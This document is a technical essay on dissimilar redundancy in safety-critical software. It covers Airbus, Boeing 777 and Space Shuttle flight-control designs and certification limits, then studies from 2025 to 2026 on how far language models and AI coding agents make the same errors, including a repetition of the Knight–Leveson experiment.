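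If the fault is in software that both ELACs share, the second may calculate the same wrong order from the same inputs and shut down too. A SEC then takes over the elevators. The pilot can still steer with the stick but loses functions that only the ELACs provide, including the automatic limits on the aircraft's attitude and angle to the airflow. If every fly-by-wire computer failed, the pilot could still mechanically control the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, and the rudder, which can also roll the aircraft.

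Traverse (2004), in slides for a conference in Toulouse, lists Airbus's last-resort back-up as earning no credit in certification, because the failures that would require it should already be extremely improbable. The A380's back-up is electrical instead of mechanical.

### Handing over instead of voting

Majority voting among three versions requires two of them to be correct at every moment. Bishop describes the Airbus design as a set of diverse self-checking pairs that need no majority. One pair controls a given function, and it either continues or withdraws. If four of the five pairs are out of action, the remaining pair can still control the aircraft.

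The design remains vulnerable to coincident failures, but it changes which ones matter. If only one channel is wrong, the worst result is the loss of a computer, unless the error does harm before the confirmation time has passed. A dangerous order also gets through if both channels of the active computer make errors that agree to within the threshold. The other computers do not outvote a pair whose channels agree, so the SECs protect against the loss of the ELACs but do not stop an ELAC that keeps giving wrong orders.

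Different parts of the design therefore need different amounts of independence. Protection against a surface moving by itself depends on how often the two channels of one computer go wrong together, while protection against losing all control depends on whether a cause that disables the ELACs also disables the SECs. The formula for a voting triple can't be used to work out either of these.

### The Boeing 777 and the single source program

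Boeing built the 777's fly-by-wire system around triple redundancy in computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communications (Yeh, 1998, *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*). Each of its three primary flight computers contains three computing lanes, so nine lanes calculate the control laws at the same time.

Unlike Airbus, Boeing compares the outputs of computers that have equal roles. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes two rounds of comparison. Within each computer, two lanes can exclude a third whose output differs from theirs. The three computers then exchange their commands for each actuator, and each selects the middle value. If the three commands for a surface were 2.0, 2.1 and 9.0 degrees, all three computers would send 2.1. Selecting the middle value excludes a single extreme value without requiring any two to be equal, which is useful because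 the values seldom match to the last digit.

The nine lanes, which Bartley calls identical, are identical only in function. The three lanes in each computer use different microprocessors. Keith Hill, who was Boeing's chief engineer for the 777's embedded software, writes in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* (Hill 1997) that Boeing first planned to write the source code in three languages. After long study, it decided to write the code once, in Ada, and compile it for the three microprocessors. Different processors protect against a chip design mistake, and separate compilation can expose a compiler mistake. If the Ada program itself is wrong, however, all nine lanes will produce the same wrong output.

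The magazine *Computer Weekly* quoted experts who accused Boeing of defying the principles of dissimilar redundancy. Hill replied that each approach had advantages and disadvantages, and that the change had increased Boeing's costs in the short term. Hill was defending a decision he had been responsible for, but Yeh also gives technical reasons for it. Bernd, a contributor to an online forum for pilots, quotes a passage from the 1998 paper in which Yeh cites research at UCLA and elsewhere that found similar errors in independently developed programs. In Boeing's experience, errors came most often from requirements that were wrong or that programmers had misunderstood. Separate versions do little against wrong requirements, and Yeh thought that keeping the teams apart could make misunderstandings more likely.

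The objection is that rules keeping teams apart to preserve independence prevent much of the communication between programmers and the engineers who write the requirements. Programmers who talk regularly with those engineers can correct misunderstandings, and they can warn of limitations while the requirements are still changing. UCLA's researchers had tried to solve the problem by sending written questions through a coordinator, but Boeing evidently valued free conversation more than the variety it would lose.

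Boeing protected the aircraft against a mistake in the common program. Four further units, which use mainly analogue circuits, connect the pilot's controls and the flight computers to the actuators. In what Boeing calls direct mode, these units ignore commands from the primary flight computers, so the pilot does not depend on the Ada program. Mechanical cables also link the pilot's controls to two of the spoiler panels and to an alternative control for the stabiliser. Unlike Airbus, which put some of the variety into the software itself, Boeing put it into the equipment around the software.

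### The Space Shuttle's backup program

NASA's Space Shuttle had five identical computers. During launch and landing, four of them ran the same primary program, from IBM, and compared their outputs. Those comparisons could reveal a broken computer but not a mistake in the program, so the fifth computer ran a smaller backup program that Rockwell had written separately. The backup did only what the crew needed to reach orbit or return safely. It took over only if an astronaut pressed a button, which no crew ever had to do in flight.

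To be ready to take over, the backup had to stay synchronised with the primary computers by monitoring their exchanges with the sensors. On 10 April 1981, shortly before the planned first launch, it could not synchronise with them, and NASA postponed the launch by two days. John Garman, a NASA software manager, published an explanation later that year. At start-up, the primary computers had scheduled some of their tasks one cycle out of step with the rest. Earlier changes to the program had created about a one in 67 chance of this at each start-up. All four primary computers had the same error, so they agreed with one another, but the backup rejected their data because they arrived in the wrong cycle.

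Comparing two different programs revealed a fault that comparing four identical ones had missed. But the fault stopped the launch only because the two programs had to work together, and the connection between them was one more part that could fail. Every dissimilar design has a connection like this, for example the threshold and confirmation time on the A320.

| Design | What differs | What stays common | Response to a disagreement |
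|---|---|---|---|
| A310 slats and flaps | Programs and microprocessors | Required function | The system disconnects |
| A320 | Two types of computer; software of the command and monitoring channels | Sensors, specification language, basic hardware design of the two channels | The computer withdraws and another takes over |
| Boeing 777 | Three microprocessors in each flight computer | Source program and control laws | Two lanes exclude the third; the computers select the middle value |
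| Space Shuttle | Primary and backup programs | Type of computer | The crew decides whether to switch |

### What certification gives credit for

European rules share the US target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers apply this target to physical faults, such as a broken wire or a burnt-out component. The rules for flight controls also require that no single failure, however unlikely, cause a catastrophe, either alone or combined with a failure that was already present but hidden.

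Briere and colleagues state that Airbus assesses physical faults both qualitatively and by calculation, but assesses design faults, which include software mistakes, only qualitatively. An applicant therefore does not multiply the failure rates of two programs and present the result to the authorities. The authorities instead examine the software's development process, including the requirements, reviews, tests and records. The most critical programs must meet the most demanding level of DO-178, the industry's software standard.

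The current edition of that standard, DO-178C, describes multiple-version dissimilar software as a way to avoid some common errors. According to the standard, engineers usually cannot measure how much protection it provides. The standard also warns that any work done before the versions separate, such as writing the shared requirements, can still introduce errors into all of them. Dissimilar versions normally serve as additional protection after each program has met its verification objectives. An applicant who wants to do less verification because of them must justify the reduction.

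Airbus did not use its four programs to justify less work on any of them. Briere and colleagues say the basic rule is to make the software as good as possible, with dissimilarity as an extra precaution. Traverse and colleagues add that no clear rule requires a manufacturer to make a system tolerate its own design faults, unless the manufacturer wants to reduce its development effort. Both positions differ from that of advocates in 1984, who expected savings on verification.

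### Why a billion hours cannot be tested

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, explained why engineers cannot simply measure whether software meets the target. A system that fails once in a billion hours would run for an average of about 114,000 years before its first failure. Their example is stricter, with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing ten copies at once would take 114,000 years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

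One failure would also be too little evidence. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would have to run to distinguish such a system from one ten times worse, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and about a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. It would have to continue until the third failure, which would take about 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

Tracking how a program improves as engineers remove its faults would still require impractically long testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program's failure probability fell from 98% to less than 0.1% per input over six versions. Assuming that this trend continued and that the program processed only one input a minute, they calculated that it would reach a failure rate of one in a billion per hour after the removal of 17 faults. Finding the last of these would take about 22 billion test inputs, or 42 years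 of testing at a thousand times normal speed. Real control programs process thousands of inputs an hour, which lengthens the test to many thousands of years.

Separate versions appear to let testers verify a very low failure rate in a reasonable time, by measuring each version's rate and calculating the combined rate. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the three-version system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing per hour.

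Without independence, the same three failure rates put only loose limits on how often the triple fails. It would never fail if the versions never failed together, but would have about a 0.5% chance of failing each hour if every failure involved exactly two versions. Butler and Finelli give a looser upper limit of about 1%. The claim of one in 100 million therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

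An engineer also cannot confirm that the versions fail independently by running them together for a feasible length of time. Suppose that each version fails once in 10,000 hours and that coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year-long test would have about a 92% chance of showing no coincident failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a coincident failure rate of three in 100 million per hour, less than 1/300 of the true rate.

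Under voting, a triple cannot be more reliable than its worst pair, so every pair must meet the target for the triple to meet it. Measuring a pair takes as long as measuring the triple. A model that allows for dependence, such as Eckhardt and Lee's, does not avoid the problem, because someone would have to check that it still holds at failure rates too low to observe. Butler and Finelli accepted that someone might find a formula that needs only measurable quantities, but they did not expect experiments to supply one.

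An experiment such as Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence for programs that fail often enough to study, but no experiment can establish it for programs that almost never fail. This is a reason to doubt the calculation that assumes independence, though separate versions may still be useful. The same limit on experiments applies to a single program. Butler and Finelli concluded that the choice between fault-tolerant software and alternatives such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

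### What service experience shows

By 2006, Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours, and Traverse and colleagues considered the record proof that the system was safe, with margins. The record is good evidence of safety, but it does not demonstrate the target rate of one catastrophe in a billion hours. Even if the system had caused no catastrophes, 40 million hours would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 75 in a billion hours. Demonstrating the target would require 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, all in aircraft with essentially the same system.

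The total also does not show how much the different programs contributed to safety. Airbus did not fly a comparison fleet with the same program in every flight control computer, and the aircraft also had good sensors, long testing and trained pilots. Individual incidents are more informative because investigators can examine which defence worked.

Traverse and colleagues report two cases where having two types of computer helped. On an A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose until both ELACs stopped working. Some ELACs contained a component whose temperature range did not match the specification. On an A340 flight, the unusual failure of a single component trapped the logic of all three primary computers until a reset restored them. In both cases, the secondary computers were of a different type and did not have the same problem.

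In both cases, one hardware problem disabled several supposedly redundant computers, though the A340 case may also have involved a weakness in the primary computers' logic. Airbus did not describe either case as a programming mistake that a separately written program had avoided. The cases therefore support using different equipment more directly than using different software.

In other incidents, the flight computers received bad data. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Australia to Malaysia on autopilot had a serious upset. Johnson and Holloway, of the University of Glasgow and NASA, quote the investigators' finding that a software anomaly had allowed "inputs from a known faulty accelerometer" to reach the primary flight computers. The anomaly was in the unit that supplies air and motion data. Using three different microprocessors did not protect against this, because each could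 calculate correctly from the same wrong measurements. Three separately written flight control programs would also have received those measurements.

An Airbus A330 had a related problem in October 2008. Cousot (2009) reproduces a preliminary account from the Australian investigators, which says that one of the aircraft's three data units produced random spikes and the aircraft pitched nose-down twice. The crew recovered within seconds, and the aircraft lost at most 650 feet. In their final report, the investigators found that the spikes led to the pitching because the primary computers' algorithm for filtering measurements of the aircraft's angle to the airflow could not handle a particular pattern of repeated spikes. The limitation was in the design, so comparing two channels that followed that design could not be relied on to expose it. The secondary computers were available, but they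 take over only when a primary computer gives up control.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down without a command, and several people were injured. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor. The company warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to replace the affected version of the ELAC before further normal flights. About 6,000 A320-family aircraft needed the correction. Engineers reinstalled an earlier version of the software on most of them, while some older aircraft needed new hardware.

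The official accounts from November 2025 do not attribute any limiting of the event to the dissimilar computers, which may not have helped because of how control passes between computers on the A320. If an ELAC did move the elevators wrongly, its own channels had either failed to detect the error or not yet disconnected the computer, so control would not have passed to a SEC. Radiation normally corrupts a value in one place, and comparison between channels should catch the error if the threshold and timing are right. The return to earlier software suggests that the newer version had weakened this protection. Both ELACs on the aircraft ran the same software, as did those on thousands of other aircraft, so a single event led to a correction across the fleet.

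## How far language models make the same errors, 2025–2026

Airbus and Boeing could decide which parts of their systems would differ, but a project that uses language models as programmers has to choose among products that a few companies made in similar ways. If those models make the same mistakes, asking three of them for a program may be little better than asking one. Most of the evidence comes from tests with known answers, because researchers can run hundreds of models on thousands of questions. These tests show how often different models get the same questions wrong, but they do not measure faults in programs.

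### Reasons to expect shared errors, and reasons for doubt

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code, much of which developers take from the same public websites and code repositories. If most public solutions to a geometry problem used the wrong circle, models from rival companies might all learn the mistake. Some developers also train their models on the output of other models, which can pass on mistakes. Developers tune their models by similar methods and judge them on the same public benchmarks, so they may correct the same weaknesses and overlook the same ones. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* concludes that a system built on several different models can still have one set of blind spots.

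Several factors may limit how many errors language models share. Companies mix their training data in different proportions and add private material. Many now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers or for programs that pass tests, and may remove mistakes the model learned from public text. Models are also becoming more accurate, which leaves fewer errors to share.

Researchers have tested only some of these reasons. They have compared models by company, basic design, size and accuracy, which are often public. Companies seldom publish their training data, and none of the studies described here measured how much two models' data overlapped. Nor did any isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Overlapping data is a plausible cause of shared errors, but these studies do not establish it.

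### Agreement when both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues published the largest early study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, in 2025. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

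When both models in a pair answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

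Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who have never met may choose the same wrong answer if it is an obvious one to pick. The figures therefore show that models make the same mistakes, but not that shared training is the reason.

A pair's agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher on Hugging Face and 2.2 points higher on Helm if both models came from the same company. It was 7.6 points higher on Hugging Face if they shared a basic architecture, which only that leaderboard had enough information to check. Models can also be very similar without public information that links them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

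Accuracy had a larger effect in the Helm data. By the published coefficients, when two models from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 52% of the time if both are one standard deviation below average in accuracy, and about 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above. Better models may be becoming more alike. Or improvement may first remove the scattered errors, leaving those on questions with a tempting wrong answer or an incorrect answer key, much as testing removed individual slips from human programs before it removed shared mistakes.

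Shared errors also make a model a poor oracle. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the marks overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the marking model's own counted as correct.

### Chance-adjusted agreement

Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that allows for this, called CAPA. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

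CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy explains, and 1 means they agree completely. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, but it also works with the chosen answers alone.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each question has four options. If they were independent, both would be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both would be wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and in a third of those cases they would pick the same wrong option. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.013 = 0.653. Now suppose that both are in fact right on 72 questions and give the same wrong answer on 9. The observed agreement is 0.81, so

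CAPA = (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.45.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy, as in the study by Kim and colleagues. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, which gives some support to the idea that similar tuning makes models alike. A preliminary check suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to make models differ.

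Rising accuracy can still reduce the number of shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models both err. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

*P*(both err) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two models that each err on 20% of questions, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both err on 9.8% of questions. If their error rates fall to 10% while the correlation rises to 0.5, both err on 5.5%. But the second model is no more useful as a check on the first, because it now errs on 55% of the questions the first gets wrong, up from 49%.

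### Measurements from 2026

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics questions (5.2%). A vote can't choose an answer that none of the models gave, so voting could not have raised accuracy above 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would be wrong on only 2.3% of questions. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 questions, and any question with a wrong answer key counts as a failure of every model.

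Chen also proved that correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as independence predicts. These rates fit a case with four equally likely outcomes: only the first model is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. A majority vote then fails on 25% of questions. The same rates also fit a case where the four equally likely outcomes are that no model is wrong or that exactly two are, in any of the three possible pairs. The vote then fails on 75%. Studies of pairs, including those that use CAPA, therefore cannot predict how often a majority vote of three models will be right.

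Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. A standard formula from survey sampling converts the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.391, into an equivalent number of independent voters:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

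A vote among the nine models was correct on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was correct on 71.8%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

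Models also make the same errors when they estimate quantities, a task with no tempting options to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 models made errors in the same direction on the same items. Averaging their estimates did not reduce the typical bias, but would have reduced it almost fourfold if the biases had been independent. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, too few to be the main source of the shared error.

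Few studies compare models with people. Kohli estimated that human panels provided 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three sets of items, about twice as many as the models. But the method favours the humans, because it defines the right answer as the human majority and draws their labels independently from each item's overall distribution, which leaves out any habits that particular people share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Both comparisons suggest that models share more errors than people do, but neither involved programmers.

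### How much a different company helps

Choosing models from different companies or families reduces the correlation between their errors, but only a little.

| Study | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
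| Gorbett and colleagues, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models whether claims were true, and used two kinds of classifier to infer each model's judgement from its internal activity. With the first kind, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With the second, the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered much more than whether they came from different families.

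### Hard questions or shared habits

The main challenge to these studies is that models may fail together because some questions are hard, the same effect that the difficulty function describes for programmers. In the earlier example, suppose that 75 of the 100 questions are easy and both models always get them right. On the other 25, each model independently has a 20% chance of being right and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. Each model is still right on 80 questions on average. They agree on about 81, which gives a CAPA of 0.46, almost the same as before, although the models share no habits.

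Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to remove this effect using the answers of 395 models to 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498. Zinner then estimated each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, predicted each model's chance of answering correctly, and measured whether pairs of models still failed together more often than predicted. The median remaining correlation was −0.018. The two figures are on different scales, so their difference has no exact meaning, but a remaining correlation near zero suggests that difficulty explains most of the shared failure.

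In a newer test of ten model services on 1,500 fresh questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families. In both tests, grouping models by shared failures produced groups that hardly matched a grouping by developer. In the larger test, only about 4% of the possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared, and outsiders cannot repeat the whole analysis from the published files.

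Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found a similar result on the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they noted a weakness in this kind of adjustment. Researchers estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, researchers will mistake the questions it affects for hard ones.

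When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost unrelated. Correlations between them emerged as the researchers added other companies' models, because those models could answer some of the questions that had looked hard for everyone. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement. On the Helm leaderboard, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to detect their dependence. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that matched their origins better than the subjects they were good at, which is evidence that some of the correlation is real.

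Kohli avoided this problem by measuring difficulty as the amount of disagreement among the 100 human answers. Difficulty in this sense explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the vote's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent models on the main set of items. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Questions can be hard for models but not for people, so this method may count some genuine difficulty as shared habit. For a project choosing between human and AI programmers, though, an input that most models but few people get wrong is a shared weakness of models, whatever its cause.

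### Why the cause affects the remedy but not the vote

The best way to reduce shared failures depends on their cause. If models fail together because they learned the same mistake, a model with different training, or a human programmer, may avoid it. If they fail because the task is hard, a model from another supplier will probably fail too, and the money would be better spent on a clearer specification, a better model or extra testing of the difficult cases.

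*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers some evidence that choosing different models can reduce shared errors. Tieman and Markou collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. To estimate how much structure two models' responses shared, they measured how much better the responses compressed together than separately, after allowing for their length and the characters they contained. Pairs that shared less structure were somewhat less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict fewer shared errors after accounting for shared structure. Groups of five models chosen for their structural differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of similar accuracy.

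Shared failures make a majority vote less reliable, whether they come from the models' shared habits or from the difficulty of the questions. In the example with 25 hard questions, the models have no shared habits, but a majority vote of three would be correct on only about 78 of the 100 questions, compared with 80 for a single model and about 90 for three models that failed independently. An engineer therefore has to measure how often the models fail together without adjusting for difficulty. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, find the same kind of lower limit on a majority vote's failure rate for language models that Eckhardt and Lee found for separately written programs.

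### Three models searching the same code

A test by the security company Echo in November 2026 seems to contradict these results. Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three widely used open-source projects for security flaws. The models reported 446 findings, according to the company's press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026). Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, explains that Echo then removed duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker could not reach. Of the 121 possible flaws that remained, 100 were each found by a single model, 20 by two models and only one by all three.

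Models can find different flaws and still miss many of the same ones. Suppose the code contained 200 flaws and each of three models found 40 that the other two missed. Any two models would both miss 120 flaws, and all three would miss 80. Echo could not count the shared misses because nobody had a complete list of the flaws. Its test also gave the models more freedom than a multiple-choice question does, because each could choose where to look and what to look for.

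Some of the variation between the models' findings may have been due to chance. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, reports that each model searched each project only once, so the results do not show how much a second search by the same model would have differed from its first. GLM-5.3 also wrote the trial attacks that Echo used to check all three models' findings. Echo has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a service that uses several models to search for flaws.

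The test still supports using more than one model to review code, where a single correct report is enough. Requiring two of the three models to agree would have discarded 100 of the 121 possible flaws. Only Claude Mythos found the flaw that lets a 512-byte input crash a program that uses a popular file-archiving package. According to Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie, GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol examined it for a different kind of attack.

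## The Knight–Leveson experiment repeated with AI coding agents, 2026

Question-and-answer tests do not show whether programs written by different models fail on the same inputs. In June 2026, Ron and colleagues, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the Université de Montréal, repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI systems in place of students. The AI programs failed less often than the students' programs, but when one failed, others were much more likely to fail on the same input.

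### Sixty-nine attempts, forty-eight programs

The programmers were coding agents, which are language models equipped with software that lets them write, run and correct programs. Ron and colleagues combined five such software systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini tool and OpenCode) with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination wrote the launch interceptor program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

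Every agent received the 1986 specification word for word, 15 sample inputs with their correct outputs, and the function that compares real numbers to six digits. The instructions suggested no algorithm. The acceptance test of 200 random inputs and the definition of failure came from the original experiment. Ron and colleagues wrote a new oracle in Python and checked it with 82 small tests.

Forty-eight programs passed. Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 did not deliver the required program and 5 crashed at once. Only 4 of the 52 programs that ran gave a wrong output. All six of Cursor's programs passed, compared with about half of those from Gemini and OpenCode.

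### 429 inputs

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. The worst failed 10,469 times, and the mean was 387 failures per version. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs. The formula that Knight and Leveson used for independent failures predicts 115 such inputs, with a standard deviation of 10.7. The observed count is about 29 standard deviations higher, so the agents' versions did not fail independently.

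This test counts an input once, whether two versions fail on it or twenty, so it hides the main difference between the experiments. No input made more than 8 of the 27 student versions fail, but by the calculation below, 419 inputs each made 18 of the 48 agent versions fail. By this test alone, the agents seem less alike than the students. The student versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, almost ten times the 127 that independence predicted, while the ratio for the agents is less than four.

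About three-quarters of the 115 predicted coincidences involve the version that failed 10,469 times. Without that version, the prediction would drop to about 31, while the observed count would stay at 429.

Using different languages or suppliers did not prevent versions from sharing failures. In 121 pairs, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs, although 81 of these pairs combined two programming languages and 87 combined two agent systems.

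### The wrong circle

Most of the coincident failures occurred because programs used the circumcircle of three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. Hoover and McCullough had found the same mistake in a student program in 1994. In the agents' programs, it affected conditions 9 and 14 of the task.

Ron and colleagues print part of a Pascal program by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that makes this mistake. The program first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the permitted circle, then calculates the radius of the circumcircle and compares it with the limit.

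The program gives the wrong answer for the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2) with a limit of 4.5. The two most distant points are 8 apart, which is less than the diameter of 9, so the first check succeeds. The circumcircle has its centre at (4, −3) and a radius of 5, which exceeds the limit, so the program reports that the points do not fit. They do fit, because a circle of radius 4 centred on (4, 0) contains all three. The program would have given the right answer with a limit below 4 or above 5.

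Even a limit between 4 and 5 may not produce a wrong output, because another set of points that is actually too wide can mask the error. Masking may also explain why the Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14, although condition 2 makes the same check on consecutive points. An input usually contains more sets of consecutive points than sets with the required spacing, so masking is more likely in condition 2.

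The fault was hard to catch because it appears only under these conditions. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A 95% chance of exposing the fault would require about 7,150 random tests, but one test designed around a suitable flat triangle would be enough.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this does not explain the largest one. The specification asks whether the points "cannot all be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, which has only one meaning. The programs got the geometry wrong, as the students' programs had when they missed a case of three points in a line. The mistake does not have to come from shared training data either. Most people learn to draw the circumcircle through three points, and a human programmer had confused the two circles decades earlier.

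### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues did not publish the number of failures for each version, but their summary figures are enough to reconstruct it. The reconstructed counts in the following table reproduce the reported mean, the upper percentiles, the 121 identical pairs, the predicted 115 coincidences and the correlations between versions in different languages.

| Number of versions | Failures in each | Failures in common with other versions |
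|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 10 | All 10, with each other |
| 1 | 435 | None |
| 16 | 419 | All 419, with one another |
| 1 | 969 | The same 419 |
| 1 | 10,469 | The same 419 |

Eighteen versions (eight in Rust, five in Pascal and five in Python) therefore fail on the same 419 inputs. The 48 versions form 17,296 triples, and a triple fails on these inputs if it contains at least two of the 18. Of these triples, 816 consist entirely of the 18 versions, and another 153 × 30 = 4,590 contain two of them and one of the other 30, so 5,406 triples fail on these inputs.

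The two versions with 10 failures each appear together in 46 further triples. That leaves

17,296 − 5,406 − 46 = 11,844

triples that never fail, exactly the number that Ron and colleagues reported. The average also agrees:

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99 failures per million inputs.

The reconstruction explains why voting cut the mean failure rate only threefold, from 387 to 131 per million. About 230 of the average version's 387 failures came from mistakes that affected one version at a time. For example, one program measured the distance from a point to a line segment where the specification required the distance to the whole line. Others left out checks for inputs with too few points. Voting removed all these failures, including more than 10,000 from the worst program.

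The circle fault accounts for the other 157 failures per million. Voting reduced these only to 131, because 38% of the versions had the fault and 31% of the triples included at least two versions with it. Adding versions would help slowly. With five versions instead of three, the vote would still fail about 111 times per million. If more than half of the agents' programs had contained the fault, voting would have increased the number of failures it caused.

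### Students and agents on the same measures

The next table compares these results with those for the students' versions. Failures are per million inputs, and the averages for pairs and the student triples were calculated from the published counts.

| Measure | 27 student versions | 48 agent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Versions with no failures | 22% | 56% |
| Mean failures of a single version | 702 | 387 |
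| Median failures of a single version | 97 | 0 |
| Average pair, both failing | 13 | 57 |
| Average triple, at least two failing | 37 | 131 |
| Reduction from voting | 19-fold | 3-fold |
| Most versions failing on one input | 8 of 27 | 18 of 48 |

The average agent version failed a little more than half as often as the average student version, but the average agent triple failed three and a half times as often as the average student triple. When one agent version failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 15% of the time, compared with about 2% for the students. Agent pairs failed together roughly 550 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and student pairs 36 times as often.

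Running two programs and stopping when their outputs differ would also have helped less with agents' programs than with students'. Two student programs both failed on 54 times fewer inputs than a single program did on average, compared with seven times fewer for agents. Two programs with the circle fault will also usually produce the same wrong output, so comparing their outputs would not stop them.

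Almost all of the agents' coincident failures came from one mistake, which 38% of their versions contained. Brilliant and colleagues had found that the students' coincident failures came from a mixture of shared and unrelated mistakes. The students' most common fault occurred in 15% of their versions.

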